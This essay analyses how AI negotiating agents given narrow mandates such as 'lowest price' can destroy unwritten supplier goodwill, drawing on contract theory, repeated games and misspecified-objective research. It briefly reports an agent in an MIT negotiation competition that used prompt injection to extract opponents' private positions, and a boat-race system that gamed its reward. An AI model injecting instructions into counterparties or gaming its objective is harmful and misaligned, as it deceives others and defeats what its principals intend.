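# How AI agents acting for principals should weigh unwritten relational value

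## Why principals leave the value of relationships out of their instructions

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. People and firms now use them to buy, sell and negotiate. They usually tell the agent what to get and how much it may spend, but seldom mention what it is worth to stay on good terms with the other side. Human buyers have always worked under instructions with the same gap, and economists and lawyers were studying it long before software began buying things.

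Suppose a manufacturer has bought a part from the same supplier for years. The contract is about to run out, and the manufacturer tells a purchasing agent to renew it at the lowest price. The supplier has rushed orders when the manufacturer planned badly and has forgiven late payment, though it had no obligation to do either. The agent could force the price down further by threatening to leave, and the supplier would sign but would do no more favours. The instruction doesn't settle whether the agent should make the threat.

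The manufacturer is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom someone acts. The *agent* is the one who acts, here an AI system, though it could also be a human employee. The supplier is the *counterparty*. The agent's *mandate* is the goal, limits and instructions that the manufacturer has actually given it. "Renew at the lowest price" is a *narrow mandate*, meaning one that contains a single measurable goal and leaves out everything else.

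The supply contract has gaps too. It fixes a price, quantities and delivery dates, but doesn't cover what happens if a machine breaks down and the manufacturer needs parts early. An *incomplete contract* leaves open what the parties must do in some situations, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver peas next Tuesday for a fixed sum. Although the promise looks complete, neither party intends that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

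The broken machine is covered by a *relational contract*, an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. The supplier rushes the order because it hopes to sell parts to the manufacturer next year too. The idea owes much to the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay and his 1963 study of how businesses treat their contracts. *Relational value* is what the manufacturer stands to gain, beyond the terms of the present deal, if this arrangement continues to work well.

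### What relational value leaves out

A part's market price does not include relational value. Two suppliers may quote the same price for the same part when only one of them would rush an order in an emergency, and an agent comparing the quotes would see no difference. If the supplier willing to rush orders charged a fee each time, the favour would become an ordinary contracted service and the agent could take it into account.

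The value of a relationship also differs from reputation. If other firms hear that the manufacturer squeezes its suppliers, they may quote it worse terms. But the supplier could also withdraw its favours quietly, and the manufacturer would lose the relationship while keeping its reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists have modelled both penalties, the end of a valuable relationship and the damage to a firm's reputation that loses it business elsewhere. Legal scholars in the sociological tradition add others, including guilt and shame.

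Guilt and shame belong with kindness, which is a different motive. The manufacturer might want to spare the supplier hardship for the supplier's own sake, and could still want this on the last order, when no future dealings remain and relational value is zero. It is good for a principal to want this, but an agent should not assume it. An agent that concedes on price to be agreeable is spending the manufacturer's money on a cause the manufacturer never chose. The argument for counting relational value does not depend on generosity, because the manufacturer itself gains.

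The gain also doesn't go to the agent. A human purchasing manager has to call the same supplier next spring, so they have their own reasons to stay on good terms. An AI agent started for a single renewal won't deal with the supplier again. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of contracts that AI agents draw up among themselves, makes the related point that such agents may lack the stable reputation that sustains long-term reciprocity, because people can create and shut them down at will. The manufacturer has such a reputation and will still be around when the next machine breaks.

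### Reasons for the silence

The manufacturer may value the relationship without mentioning it in a purchasing instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists and lawyers have found for gaps in contracts, and most of them apply to such an instruction with little change.

The simplest reason principals leave out the value of a relationship is that they didn't think of it. The person who writes the instruction may work in finance and know a supplier only as a line in the accounts, while someone on the factory floor dealt with that supplier on rushed orders. Economists call this bounded rationality, meaning that people cannot foresee every circumstance that will matter.

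Even a principal who thinks of a relationship's value may find that writing it down takes more work than it seems to be worth. Someone would have to go through the old orders, count the favours and estimate what the factory would have lost without them, all for one part among thousands. Automation probably makes this worse. Liang and Xu (2026) observe in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that it can extend bargaining to suppliers that firms could not afford to negotiate with individually. A firm that has no one available to negotiate with a supplier is unlikely to have someone write down what that supplier is worth.

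People also differ in their skill at writing instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold in an experimental market, and found that who wrote the instructions often mattered more to the outcome than shared information or code. They call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own objective "machine fluency" (quoted in *Agentic interactions*, a 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper).

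Goodwill is also hard to put into words that anyone could check. The manufacturer can specify a price as a number, but it can only guess whether the supplier would still be willing to rush an order next winter. Even afterwards, it could not easily tell whether its agent had done any damage, since a supplier that turns down a rush job may simply be busy. People who draft contracts leave out terms like this because no court could verify them, or could do so only at great expense. A manager who wants to judge an agent by its results has much the same reason to stick to price.

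Principals leave some gaps because they mean to fill them later. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge settle it. Similarly, the manufacturer may expect to see a draft and add "but keep them happy" then. This works less well with an agent that does not ask questions than with a human buyer who checks in when something looks wrong. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that gives AI agents underspecified tasks, agents complied less well with constraints that were unclear and made few requests for clarification about them. These constraints covered matters such as which data an agent may open and which changes need approval. The worth of a supplier is harder to state, so agents may do no better at asking about it.

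The remaining reason is strategic. A principal who knows the value of a relationship may keep quiet about it because raising the subject would give that private information away. If the supplier learns that the manufacturer would pay well over the going rate to keep it, it will ask for more. Writing the figure into an AI agent's mandate creates a new way for it to leak. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a competition, led by researchers at MIT, that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high-performing agents used prompt injection, planting instructions in the text its opponents had to process, to trick them into revealing their private positions. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, gives a similar warning about gullible bots in MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI meets negotiation*.

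A principal may also want an agent that bargains as if the relationship did not matter. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025), credits Thomas Schelling with the idea that it often helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for agreement than oneself. A principal can choose a human negotiator only from the people available, but can in theory set an AI agent's preferences almost freely. Among the factors that Liang and Xu varied in 9,840 negotiations between language models, the patience that the prompts assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gains. A firm can set that patience regardless of how much delay would actually hurt it. Hadfield and Koh see a danger that, if both sides do this, a race to the bottom will destroy the gains they were bargaining over.

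These reasons call for different conduct from the agent, even though the manufacturer would type the same instruction, "renew at the lowest price", in each case. A manufacturer that forgot about the relationship, or could not be bothered to describe it, would presumably want the agent to consider it. One that kept quiet for strategic reasons would want the agent to consider it without letting the supplier notice, or perhaps to bluff but stop short of a real break. A manufacturer that already plans to make the part itself next year, and no longer needs the supplier's favours, would also give this instruction because it has nothing to add.

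### The same gap in the design of AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assembled their list to make a point about AI. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains a system by specifying a reward function, a rule that gives a value to every action in every situation. The designer wants the rule to match what people care about, but it never quite does. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

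Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that faulty reward functions and incomplete contracts have largely the same causes. Designers, like people drafting contracts, cannot think of every contingency, and they limit the effort they spend. They leave out what no known technique can teach, much as contracts leave out what no court could verify. They also plan to revise the reward function later, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. The two conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so better drafting alone will not eliminate them.

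They concede that the strategic reasons carry over less obviously to machines, since designers do not bargain with them over the reward. This reservation is much weaker for a purchasing agent. The manufacturer is hiding information from the supplier, not from the agent, but that information could leak through the agent's instructions.

The parallel fails once someone starts work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier research on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and a vase is later placed in its path. The robot is rewarded for carrying boxes and isn't penalized for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired under an equivalent contract, with a rate per box and no clause about vases, would walk around it because her agreement includes *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that come from law, custom or past dealings.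 If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed.

The supplier's goodwill is like the vase, but harder to see. An agent that has only the old contract and a list of competing quotes has no sign that there is goodwill it could damage. It would need the history of rushed orders and late payments, which may be in emails or in one employee's memory.

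An agent may sometimes be right to put other needs ahead of the relationship. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary their example to show how priorities can change. The boxes may contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase may be sacred to the people waiting for treatment. Likewise, a manufacturer about to run out of cash may need the lower price more than future favours. Because priorities depend on circumstances in this way, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could build the right norms into a system in advance, and look instead to agents that can consult the norms of the community around them.

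### Agents that now buy and negotiate

By late 2026 firms were routinely giving AI agents narrow mandates. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms with suppliers of frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies can now give agents a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person. The executive in charge told Shao that buyers are responsible for setting those guardrails. Consumers are getting similar tools. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) presents a gateway and terms for customers' shopping agents, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes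 a way for agents to pay, with a security check on every purchase, that is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Another executive Shao interviewed expects people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and up, and small, frequent purchases to become fully autonomous. Agents would then buy from many long-standing suppliers of ordinary parts without human involvement.

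A budget and an approval rule limit what an agent may spend but don't specify how it should treat the seller, so the agent has to decide. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegation, says that users who give vague instructions hand the agent considerable authority over how it does the task.

Hadfield and Koh discuss this problem for AI agents that work together inside a firm. They write that relational contracts succeed among people partly because people "fill in the gaps" from shared norms, so nobody has to specify every contingency in advance. AI agents are typically trained to optimise narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and Hadfield and Koh ask how anyone could build agents with *normative competence*, the ability to recognise and apply the unwritten rules of a setting. They add that relational contracts usually depend on payments that let one side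 make things up to the other. An agent told to get the lowest price is badly placed to do that, because every concession it makes counts against it.

The problem looks at least as hard between firms, which share fewer habits than colleagues do and have no common boss to settle disputes. Keeping a person involved may help. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with a three-player trading game, found that players did better when they delegated to an AI than when they made the decisions themselves. But it acknowledges that human caution, which it calls "relational preservation", may be worth more in lasting collaborations than a single session could show.

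Hadfield and Koh's remark about narrow training applies better to a system trained on one reward than to a general language model, whose training text contains many explanations of how to treat a good supplier. Such a model may be able to state the norm, but it would still have to work out whether the manufacturer meant to set that norm aside by asking for the lowest price, and whether to decide that itself or ask the manufacturer.

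## What theory says a relationship is worth, and why a narrow mandate destroys it

Economists study the manufacturer's choice between a lower price now and favours later as a game that the same two parties play repeatedly. Their relational contract lasts only while each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, and a promise that meets this test is *self-enforcing*. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) used such games in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* to work out when informal promises hold inside a firm and when between two firms.

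### When a promise enforces itself

*Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) starts from a game by the economist David Kreps, played only once. The first player decides whether to trust the second, who then honours or betrays that trust. If the first player doesn't trust, both get nothing. If the second player honours the trust, each gets 1. A betrayal gives the second player 2, and the first loses 1. The second player does better by betraying, so the first has no reason to trust, and both get nothing when they could have had 1 each. In the running case, the supplier moves first by rushing an order, and the manufacturer then decides how to treat the supplier at renewal.

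The answer changes when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the manufacturer gets C each month while they cooperate. If it squeezes the supplier, it gets a larger amount D this month, but a smaller amount P in every later month because the favours have stopped. Squeezing therefore gains D − C once and loses C − P every month afterwards.

Later losses count for less than present ones. The *continuation factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next month's gains against this month's. It covers both the cost of waiting for money and the chance that dealings end first. A dollar one month ahead counts as δ, a dollar two months ahead as δ², and the whole series δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Keeping faith pays when

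D − C ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (C − P).

In words, the gain from cheating today can be at most δ/(1 − δ) times what cooperation adds each month. Gibbons and Henderson write the multiplier as 1/r, where r is an interest rate that includes the risk of the game ending. The two multipliers are equal when δ = 1/(1 + r).

The derivation assumes that the supplier never does another favour after one breach. It also assumes that both sides can recognise a breach, though firms often dispute whether one has occurred. Finally, it needs an uncertain ending. If everyone knew that the March order was the last, the manufacturer would lose nothing by squeezing the supplier in March. The supplier would expect this and do no favours in February, so the manufacturer would have nothing to protect in February either, and so on back to today. Gibbons and Henderson avoid this problem by making the game equally likely to end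 after any period.

### The squeeze in figures

An invented example shows how much depends on δ. The supplier delivers one batch of parts a month for $260,000, and each batch is worth $300,000 to the manufacturer. The favours make the relationship worth $10,000 a month more to the manufacturer than dealing at arm's length. Then the supplier runs short of orders. It made the parts to fit the manufacturer's machines, so it could sell the batch elsewhere for only $100,000.

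Baker and colleagues assume that two firms with no promise between them agree on a price halfway between what the goods are worth to the buyer and what they would fetch elsewhere, which here is $200,000. The manufacturer's agent can therefore save $60,000 once by threatening to walk away. Economists call this *hold-up*, which means using the other side's dependence, after it has invested in the relationship, to get better terms.

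| δ per month | Value of future favours | Result of the squeeze if the supplier certainly withdraws | Chance of withdrawal above which the squeeze loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | gains $60,000 | never loses |
| 0.8 | $40,000 | gains $20,000 | never loses |
| 6/7 (about 0.86) | $60,000 | breaks even | 100% |
| 0.95 | $190,000 | loses $130,000 | about 32% |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | loses $930,000 | about 6% |

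At δ = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so the future favours are worth $190,000. The supplier might complain but keep providing them, in which case the manufacturer gets both the saving and the favours. The squeeze therefore loses money on average only if the probability that it ends the relationship is above 60/190, or about 32%. At δ = 0.8 the favours are worth $40,000, and the squeeze pays even if the supplier is certain to withdraw them. If withdrawal is certain, the squeeze breaks even at δ = 6/7, where the multiplier is 6 and the saving equals the value of the future favours.

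Monthly values of δ can make a relationship look more durable than it is. If the manufacturer discounts later profits only slightly, δ is roughly the chance that dealings survive another month. A δ of 0.8 therefore means about a 7% chance that they survive a year, so the relationship will probably end well before then. At the switching point, the chance is about 16%. With these figures, a manufacturer that thinks it more likely than not that it will still be buying from this supplier in a year should be wary of the squeeze. This conclusion depends on the $10,000, which a manufacturer can rarely estimate well.

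If a principal scores its agent on this deal alone, the agent behaves as if δ were 0. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, so the agent squeezes the other party for $60,000 and would also do so for $600. The manufacturer's own δ may still be 0.95, in which case the agent has risked $190,000 of favours to save $600.

The damage can also come before the agent squeezes the supplier. A supplier that knows how the agent works is in the position of the first player in Kreps's one-off game. It has no reason to rush an order for a buyer that will take every advantage at renewal, so it never starts doing favours. The manufacturer sees its agent negotiating low prices and the supplier doing what the contract requires, and has no record of having lost anything.

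### What can change the answer

A shortage of parts puts the supplier in the stronger position. If other buyers would pay $260,000 for the batch, splitting the difference gives a price of $280,000, and the supplier could gain $20,000 by abandoning the usual price. Baker and colleagues find that, in general, the buyer has most to gain from reneging when market prices are low, and the supplier when they are high. They argue that widely varying prices give firms a reason to merge with their suppliers, because a buyer that owns the goods can take them whatever the market price. For a manufacturer that stays separate, part of the relationship's value is the supplier's restraint during shortages, so an estimate that counts only rushed orders is too low.

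Money makes these understandings more flexible than the bare condition suggests. Each side has its own condition to meet, but a fixed payment can move gains from the side that has plenty to the side that has too little. The separate conditions then become one, which compares the sum of the two sides' temptations with the value of their joint surplus. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work by Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson, and by Jonathan Levin, for this step.

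Suppose δ = 0.8, so the multiplier is 4, and the relationship is worth $12,000 a month to the supplier. The manufacturer's future gains are worth $40,000, less than the $60,000 it could get by squeezing the supplier, so its promise fails. The supplier's future gains are worth $48,000, more than the $20,000 it could get in a shortage, so its promise holds. If the supplier pays the manufacturer a rebate of $6,000 at the start of every month, the manufacturer's gains rise to $64,000 and the supplier's fall to $24,000, and both promises hold. Some payment of this kind had to exist because the joint surplus, $88,000, is greater than the total temptation, $80,000.

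The price can also move with the market. If both sides understand that it drops to $230,000 when the supplier is short of orders, the manufacturer can gain only another $30,000 from a squeeze, and even at δ = 0.8 it does better not to squeeze. Gibbons and Henderson describe a similar pattern, in which parties who cannot sustain full cooperation under strong temptation cooperate partially until the temptation passes. Without such an understanding, a large enough temptation ends the relationship. A purchasing agent that takes the relationship into account therefore has options besides squeezing and giving in. It can ask for a rebate or a temporary discount, and the supplier may well prefer either to losing the customer.

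A good alternative supplier weakens the promise. Baker and colleagues measure the surplus from a relationship against the best fallback available if it breaks down. If a rival supplier would provide $7,000 of the $10,000 a month, the relationship adds only $3,000 a month. At δ = 0.95 that is worth $57,000, so the squeeze is profitable. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may have lower search costs than people do. If so, the agents that negotiate with a supplier also make that supplier easier to replace, and some relationships that were once worth protecting will stop being so. An agent ought to take this real change in value into account too.

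The supplier usually can't see how good the manufacturer's outside option is. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal with private information about its outside option. When the principal has the bargaining power, it wants to understate that option, so that the other side believes its promises and works hard, and then to renege. When the other side has the power, the principal wants to overstate the option to get a larger share. A manufacturer that secretly plans to make the part itself next year fits the first case. Even if its agent sincerely promises the supplier future orders, the promise may be worthless.

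### How a single goal crowds out the rest

The repeated game shows what the manufacturer loses if its agent ignores the future. Work on incentives explains why an agent with a narrow mandate would tend to do so, even when nobody wants it to.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a home-remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the contractor has a single stock of effort to divide as he likes, that the job is worth nothing unless he puts some effort into the unmeasured qualities, and that he is willing to do a certain amount of work without extra pay.

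If the homeowner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all his effort into finishing on time, and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage he works less overall but doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. The best contract of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom consider therefore has no bonus. This holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, which matters because economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay. More generally, they find that an employer should reward a measurable task less when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. If doing one task makes the other easier, the employer can reward the measurable one more.

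Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied the electronic components industry and found that firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent representatives, when they had trouble measuring each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that their model predicts this pattern, along with lower commissions for the firm's own staff, if part of a salesperson's job is to build customers' goodwill, which nobody can measure. The evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because Anderson and Schmittlein measured how hard it was to track sales, not the goodwill itself.

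Not all of this applies to an AI agent. The contractor neglects courtesy because it takes time away from finishing the job, but a language model does not tire and needs little extra computation to write a polite message. Price and goodwill still compete, because every dollar the agent takes off the price comes out of the supplier's margin. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison, likening the trade-offs between different qualities of an AI system's output to the way effort on one task can make effort on another harder.

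Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual remedy is to split the work so that one person does what the employer can measure and another does the rest. In a factory, for example, one worker can run a machine and another can maintain it. This is harder to apply to a negotiation, because a threat to leave both lowers the price and uses up goodwill. The manufacturer can't have an agent negotiate the price and a person look after the relationship unless that person can veto the threat.

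Not scoring an agent on price is roughly like paying a contractor a fixed wage. A model trained to follow instructions may then divide its efforts as its principal wishes, perhaps more readily than the contractor would. But the homeowner tells the contractor what to care about, while the manufacturer has said only "renew at the lowest price", so even without the score, the agent hasn't been told what else to consider.

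The problem should be easier with AI in one respect, because a firm that sets its agent's score can read the formula and see that goodwill is missing from it, whereas an employer can only guess at everything a human buyer cares about. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis to AI alignment, calls the structure of the performance metric in that setting "uniquely transparent".

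### What an optimiser does with what the goal omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a starker conclusion with a model that leaves out effort. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person is better off with more of any attribute. Each attribute uses up a limited resource, so eventually the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each also has a minimum value. The agent keeps raising the value of its objective, either toward a maximum or without limit.

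Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute the objective omits ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The agent could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that does count, and score higher, so the process would not have settled down.

The gains on the mentioned attributes might make up for this, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which they do not. The possible states of the world that meet any given standard of value must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If that is true, optimising any objective that omits something eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for this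 guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. When the designers give the system only the first two, overall value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls whichever pair they choose. A price negotiation could go the same way. The first few thousand dollars in price cuts may come out of margin that the supplier hardly misses, but later cuts come out of the slack that let it rush orders.

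The first theorem applies fairly well to a purchasing agent that optimises price. The second applies less well, because losing a supplier's goodwill does only limited harm. At worst the manufacturer loses the relationship and buys elsewhere, which at δ = 0.95 costs it $190,000 against the $60,000 saved. The net loss of $130,000 is a good reason to fix the mandate, but it is far from the unlimited loss in the theorem. The total could grow if the same agent handled hundreds of suppliers.

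The assumption of complete optimisation is also doubtful. An agent has a limited number of messages to push the price down, and a language model may hold back from a threat because it was trained to be polite. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result for much more capable systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. In their model, competence causes the harm, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's abilities by the right amount produces valuable results. A weak purchasing agent might likewise leave the relationship intact because it never discovers that the supplier is short of orders. But the finding that random behaviour is safe is a poor guide to negotiation, where a clumsy agent can insult a supplier.

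Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the agent keep everything the objective omits at its present level. They prove that gains on the objective are then real gains, but concede that it's hard to get a system to leave alone a large and unknown set of things, which may well include the supplier's goodwill. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that point. This improves matters only if the agent wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. A manufacturer could do this by reviewing the negotiation after every offer, but that would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

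### A new buyer who made no promises

The agent often takes over from a human buyer who had an understanding with the supplier. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) analyses a similar handover, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. The share prices of firms involved in such takeovers tended to rise. Shleifer and Summers argue that most of the increase probably comes from losses to other people, including employees and the subcontractors who had invested in serving that particular firm, rather than from the gain in efficiency that many economists saw in it.

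Shleifer and Summers explain how a firm makes unwritten promises believable. Shareholders hire trustworthy managers and make them hard to remove, so that employees and suppliers can rely on what those managers say. A takeover lets the shareholders break the promises later, over the managers' objections. Shleifer and Summers argue that the shareholders' gains are then redistributed from the people who relied on the firm, and that the trust a corporation needs may wear away in the long run.

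A manufacturer that replaces its purchasing manager with an agent could break its unwritten promises to a supplier without meaning to. The manager remembers that the supplier forgave a late payment and knows what the firm owes it in return. The agent made no promise and may have no record of one. If it negotiates $60,000 off the next batch, the executive who introduced it can present the saving as a gain in efficiency. Some of it might be, since the agent may compare quotes faster and find real waste. But savings in the first months after a handover are weak evidence of efficiency, because that is when an agent can gain the most by breaking its predecessor's promises.

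The comparison has limits. In Shleifer and Summers's account, the takeover happens partly to break promises, whereas the manufacturer may only want cheaper administration. The manufacturer also remains in charge and can tell the agent what the old manager had agreed, so the breach is easier to prevent than in a takeover, as long as somebody asks the manager before she leaves.

### The case for a tougher delegate

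Schelling's argument about delegation gives a principal a good reason to want an agent that ignores the relationship, even though all of this suggests that the agent should count it. The manufacturer's own threat to walk away is not very believable, because it would rather pay $200,000 than go without a batch worth $300,000. Suppose it instead sends an agent that cannot pay more than $150,000, and the supplier knows this. The supplier accepts, because it can get only $100,000 for the batch elsewhere. The manufacturer saves $110,000 on the usual price instead of $60,000 because its agent cannot agree to pay more. At δ = 0.95, the squeeze now loses money only if the probability that the supplier withdraws its favours is above about 58%.

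An agent that counts relational value also runs the risk that its estimate will leak. A supplier that learns the relationship is worth $10,000 a month can demand a surcharge of $9,000 a month and expect the agent to pay. The relationship survives, but the supplier takes nearly all of its value. A supplier can't do this to an agent with a δ of 0, because that agent places no value on continuing the relationship.

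The uncertainty in the figures is another reason to bargain hard. The manufacturer can see the $60,000 but has to guess at the $10,000. People who deal with a supplier every week may overrate that supplier because they like the person on the phone. A supplier that has always faced hard bargaining has also not relied on better treatment, so bargaining hard again breaks no promise.

These are serious points, but each has a limit. Schelling's tough delegate works only if the supplier knows about the ceiling and believes that nobody will raise it. A supplier that suspects a bluff can ask to speak to the manufacturer. The threat of a surcharge has the same weakness as the manufacturer's threat to leave, since the supplier would also lose a relationship that is worth $12,000 a month to it. An agent can know what the relationship is worth and still refuse to pay extra for it. Toughness helps to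 divide a sum whose size is already settled, but favours add to the sum, and the supplier decides whether to do them before anyone negotiates how to divide it.

Toughness also works less well when both sides choose it. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a "preference selection game", in which each principal first chooses its agent's preferences and the agents then bargain. In the running case, the two sides are dividing $200,000, the difference between the batch's value to the manufacturer and its value elsewhere. Suppose two ordinary agents take $100,000 each, while a tough agent insists on $150,000 and leaves an ordinary one with $50,000. Two tough agents reach no deal, and both sides get nothing.

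A principal does better sending a tough agent against an ordinary one, but an ordinary agent against a tough one. If the principals choose without seeing each other's choice, and neither has a way to claim the tough role, then in equilibrium each sends a tough agent half the time. A quarter of the negotiations fail, and each side averages $75,000, when both could have had $100,000 by sending ordinary agents. Hadfield and Koh warn of this destruction of surplus. They call it a possibility, which seems right, because the example has another outcome. If one side commits first and the other can see it, the second does best to send an ordinary agent. The first side then gets a larger share, but no deal is lost. The race to send tough agents does most harm when principals can make their agents stubborn easily and in secret.

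Schelling's argument doesn't require the agent to ignore the future. Patience in a negotiation, which Liang and Xu varied in their experiments with language models, is a willingness to hold out for better terms in the current deal. The continuation factor concerns later deals. A manufacturer could send an agent that holds out stubbornly for $240,000 but refuses to exploit a month in which the supplier has no other orders. The manufacturer would have to choose that figure with its own δ in mind. If it instead tells the agent to get "the lowest price", the figure becomes whatever the supplier will accept.

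## What firms say they do with their contracts

In the early 1960s, American manufacturers told Stewart Macaulay that they often did business without careful contracts and hardly ever sued. Economists then had to explain why anyone kept their word. *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic's 2016 study of Californian firms, traces much of the theory of self-enforcing promises to this puzzle.

The interviews also help show how much an AI agent should rely on a written contract, since that depends partly on what people in the trade do with theirs. An agent that takes over the manufacturer's purchasing will find the supply contract in the files and perhaps little else.

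### Macaulay's manufacturers

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Later accounts tend to call the companies 43 Wisconsin businesses, though two had no plants in the state. Seventeen made machinery, and none made food, textiles, scientific instruments or petroleum products. The interviews ranged from a half-hour brush-off by a busy sales manager to a six-hour talk with a corporation's general counsel. Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that his choice of firms might have biased the results considerably.

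He used "contract" to mean two things, careful planning for whatever might happen and the use or threat of legal penalties. These don't always go together. General Motors and an aluminium supplier might plan ten years of dealings in detail and never look at the document again, while an estate agent with a casual agreement might threaten to sue over it.

Firms nearly always agreed on what the seller would deliver and at what price. They paid less attention to what would happen if circumstances changed or someone performed badly, and the least to whether a court could enforce the deal. Seven people told Macaulay that their firms regularly agreed to buy or sell whatever quantity the buyer needed, though Wisconsin courts probably would not have enforced such contracts. None of the seven thought this mattered, including three company lawyers who knew the law.

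Most of the larger firms printed standard terms on the back of their order forms. But the seller often replied with its own form, which had different terms on the back, and nobody compared the two. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay asked said this happened frequently, and they treated the purchase as settled unless one of the supplier's terms was really objectionable. One packaging maker checked its orders from selected days in four years. In each year, between 59.5% and 75% of the orders had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though the firm printed each customer's design on the packaging and couldn't sell it to anyone else.

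In practice, buyers could often cancel orders on easier terms than the law gave them. A buyer who cancelled legally owed the seller its expenses so far plus its expected profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said that they often had to accept cancellations. A lawyer with large industrial clients recalled that, early in his career, they objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they didn't think they had done anything wrong.

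In a dispute, one purchasing agent said, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. Only five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute in which lawyers negotiated for both sides, and none had been through a trial. Court filings are consistent with the interviews. Of the 58,293 civil cases filed in US federal district courts in the 1961 fiscal year, 2,779 concerned private contracts. According to a later review by Macaulay, *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract*, research from countries with quite different economies also finds that parties in long-term relationships avoid or settle their disputes.

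Macaulay thought several things served in place of contracts. The people who wrote and read specifications knew the customs of the trade, which filled the gaps, and buyers could usually test a product to check that it was what they had ordered. That left little room for honest disagreement about whether the seller had performed. Sellers also wanted repeat orders, and some buyers sent their suppliers' top managers "report cards". A salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for five to 25 years, and both heard the gossip at trade meetings about firms that let people down.

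Buyers had reasons to behave well too. Sellers rationed scarce goods after the Second World War, and Macaulay observed that a buyer facing such a risk had to build up goodwill beforehand. The manufacturer's interest in rushed orders is similar. He also noted that unusually demanding buyers became known for it, and that suppliers who still dealt with them gave only what those buyers could force out of them. A purchasing agent that always insists on the lowest price could earn the manufacturer the same reputation.

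An agent that has read only the order form may waste money as well as goodwill. If the manufacturer no longer needs next month's batch, the agent might pay the supplier's whole lost profit when the supplier expected no more than the cost of scrapped steel. But the agent also needs to know what the form contains. Macaulay found that legal rights could influence a negotiation even when nobody mentioned them, because it matters whether a firm is claiming a right both sides accept or asking for a favour. An agent that can't tell which it is doing won't know when the manufacturer owes something in return.

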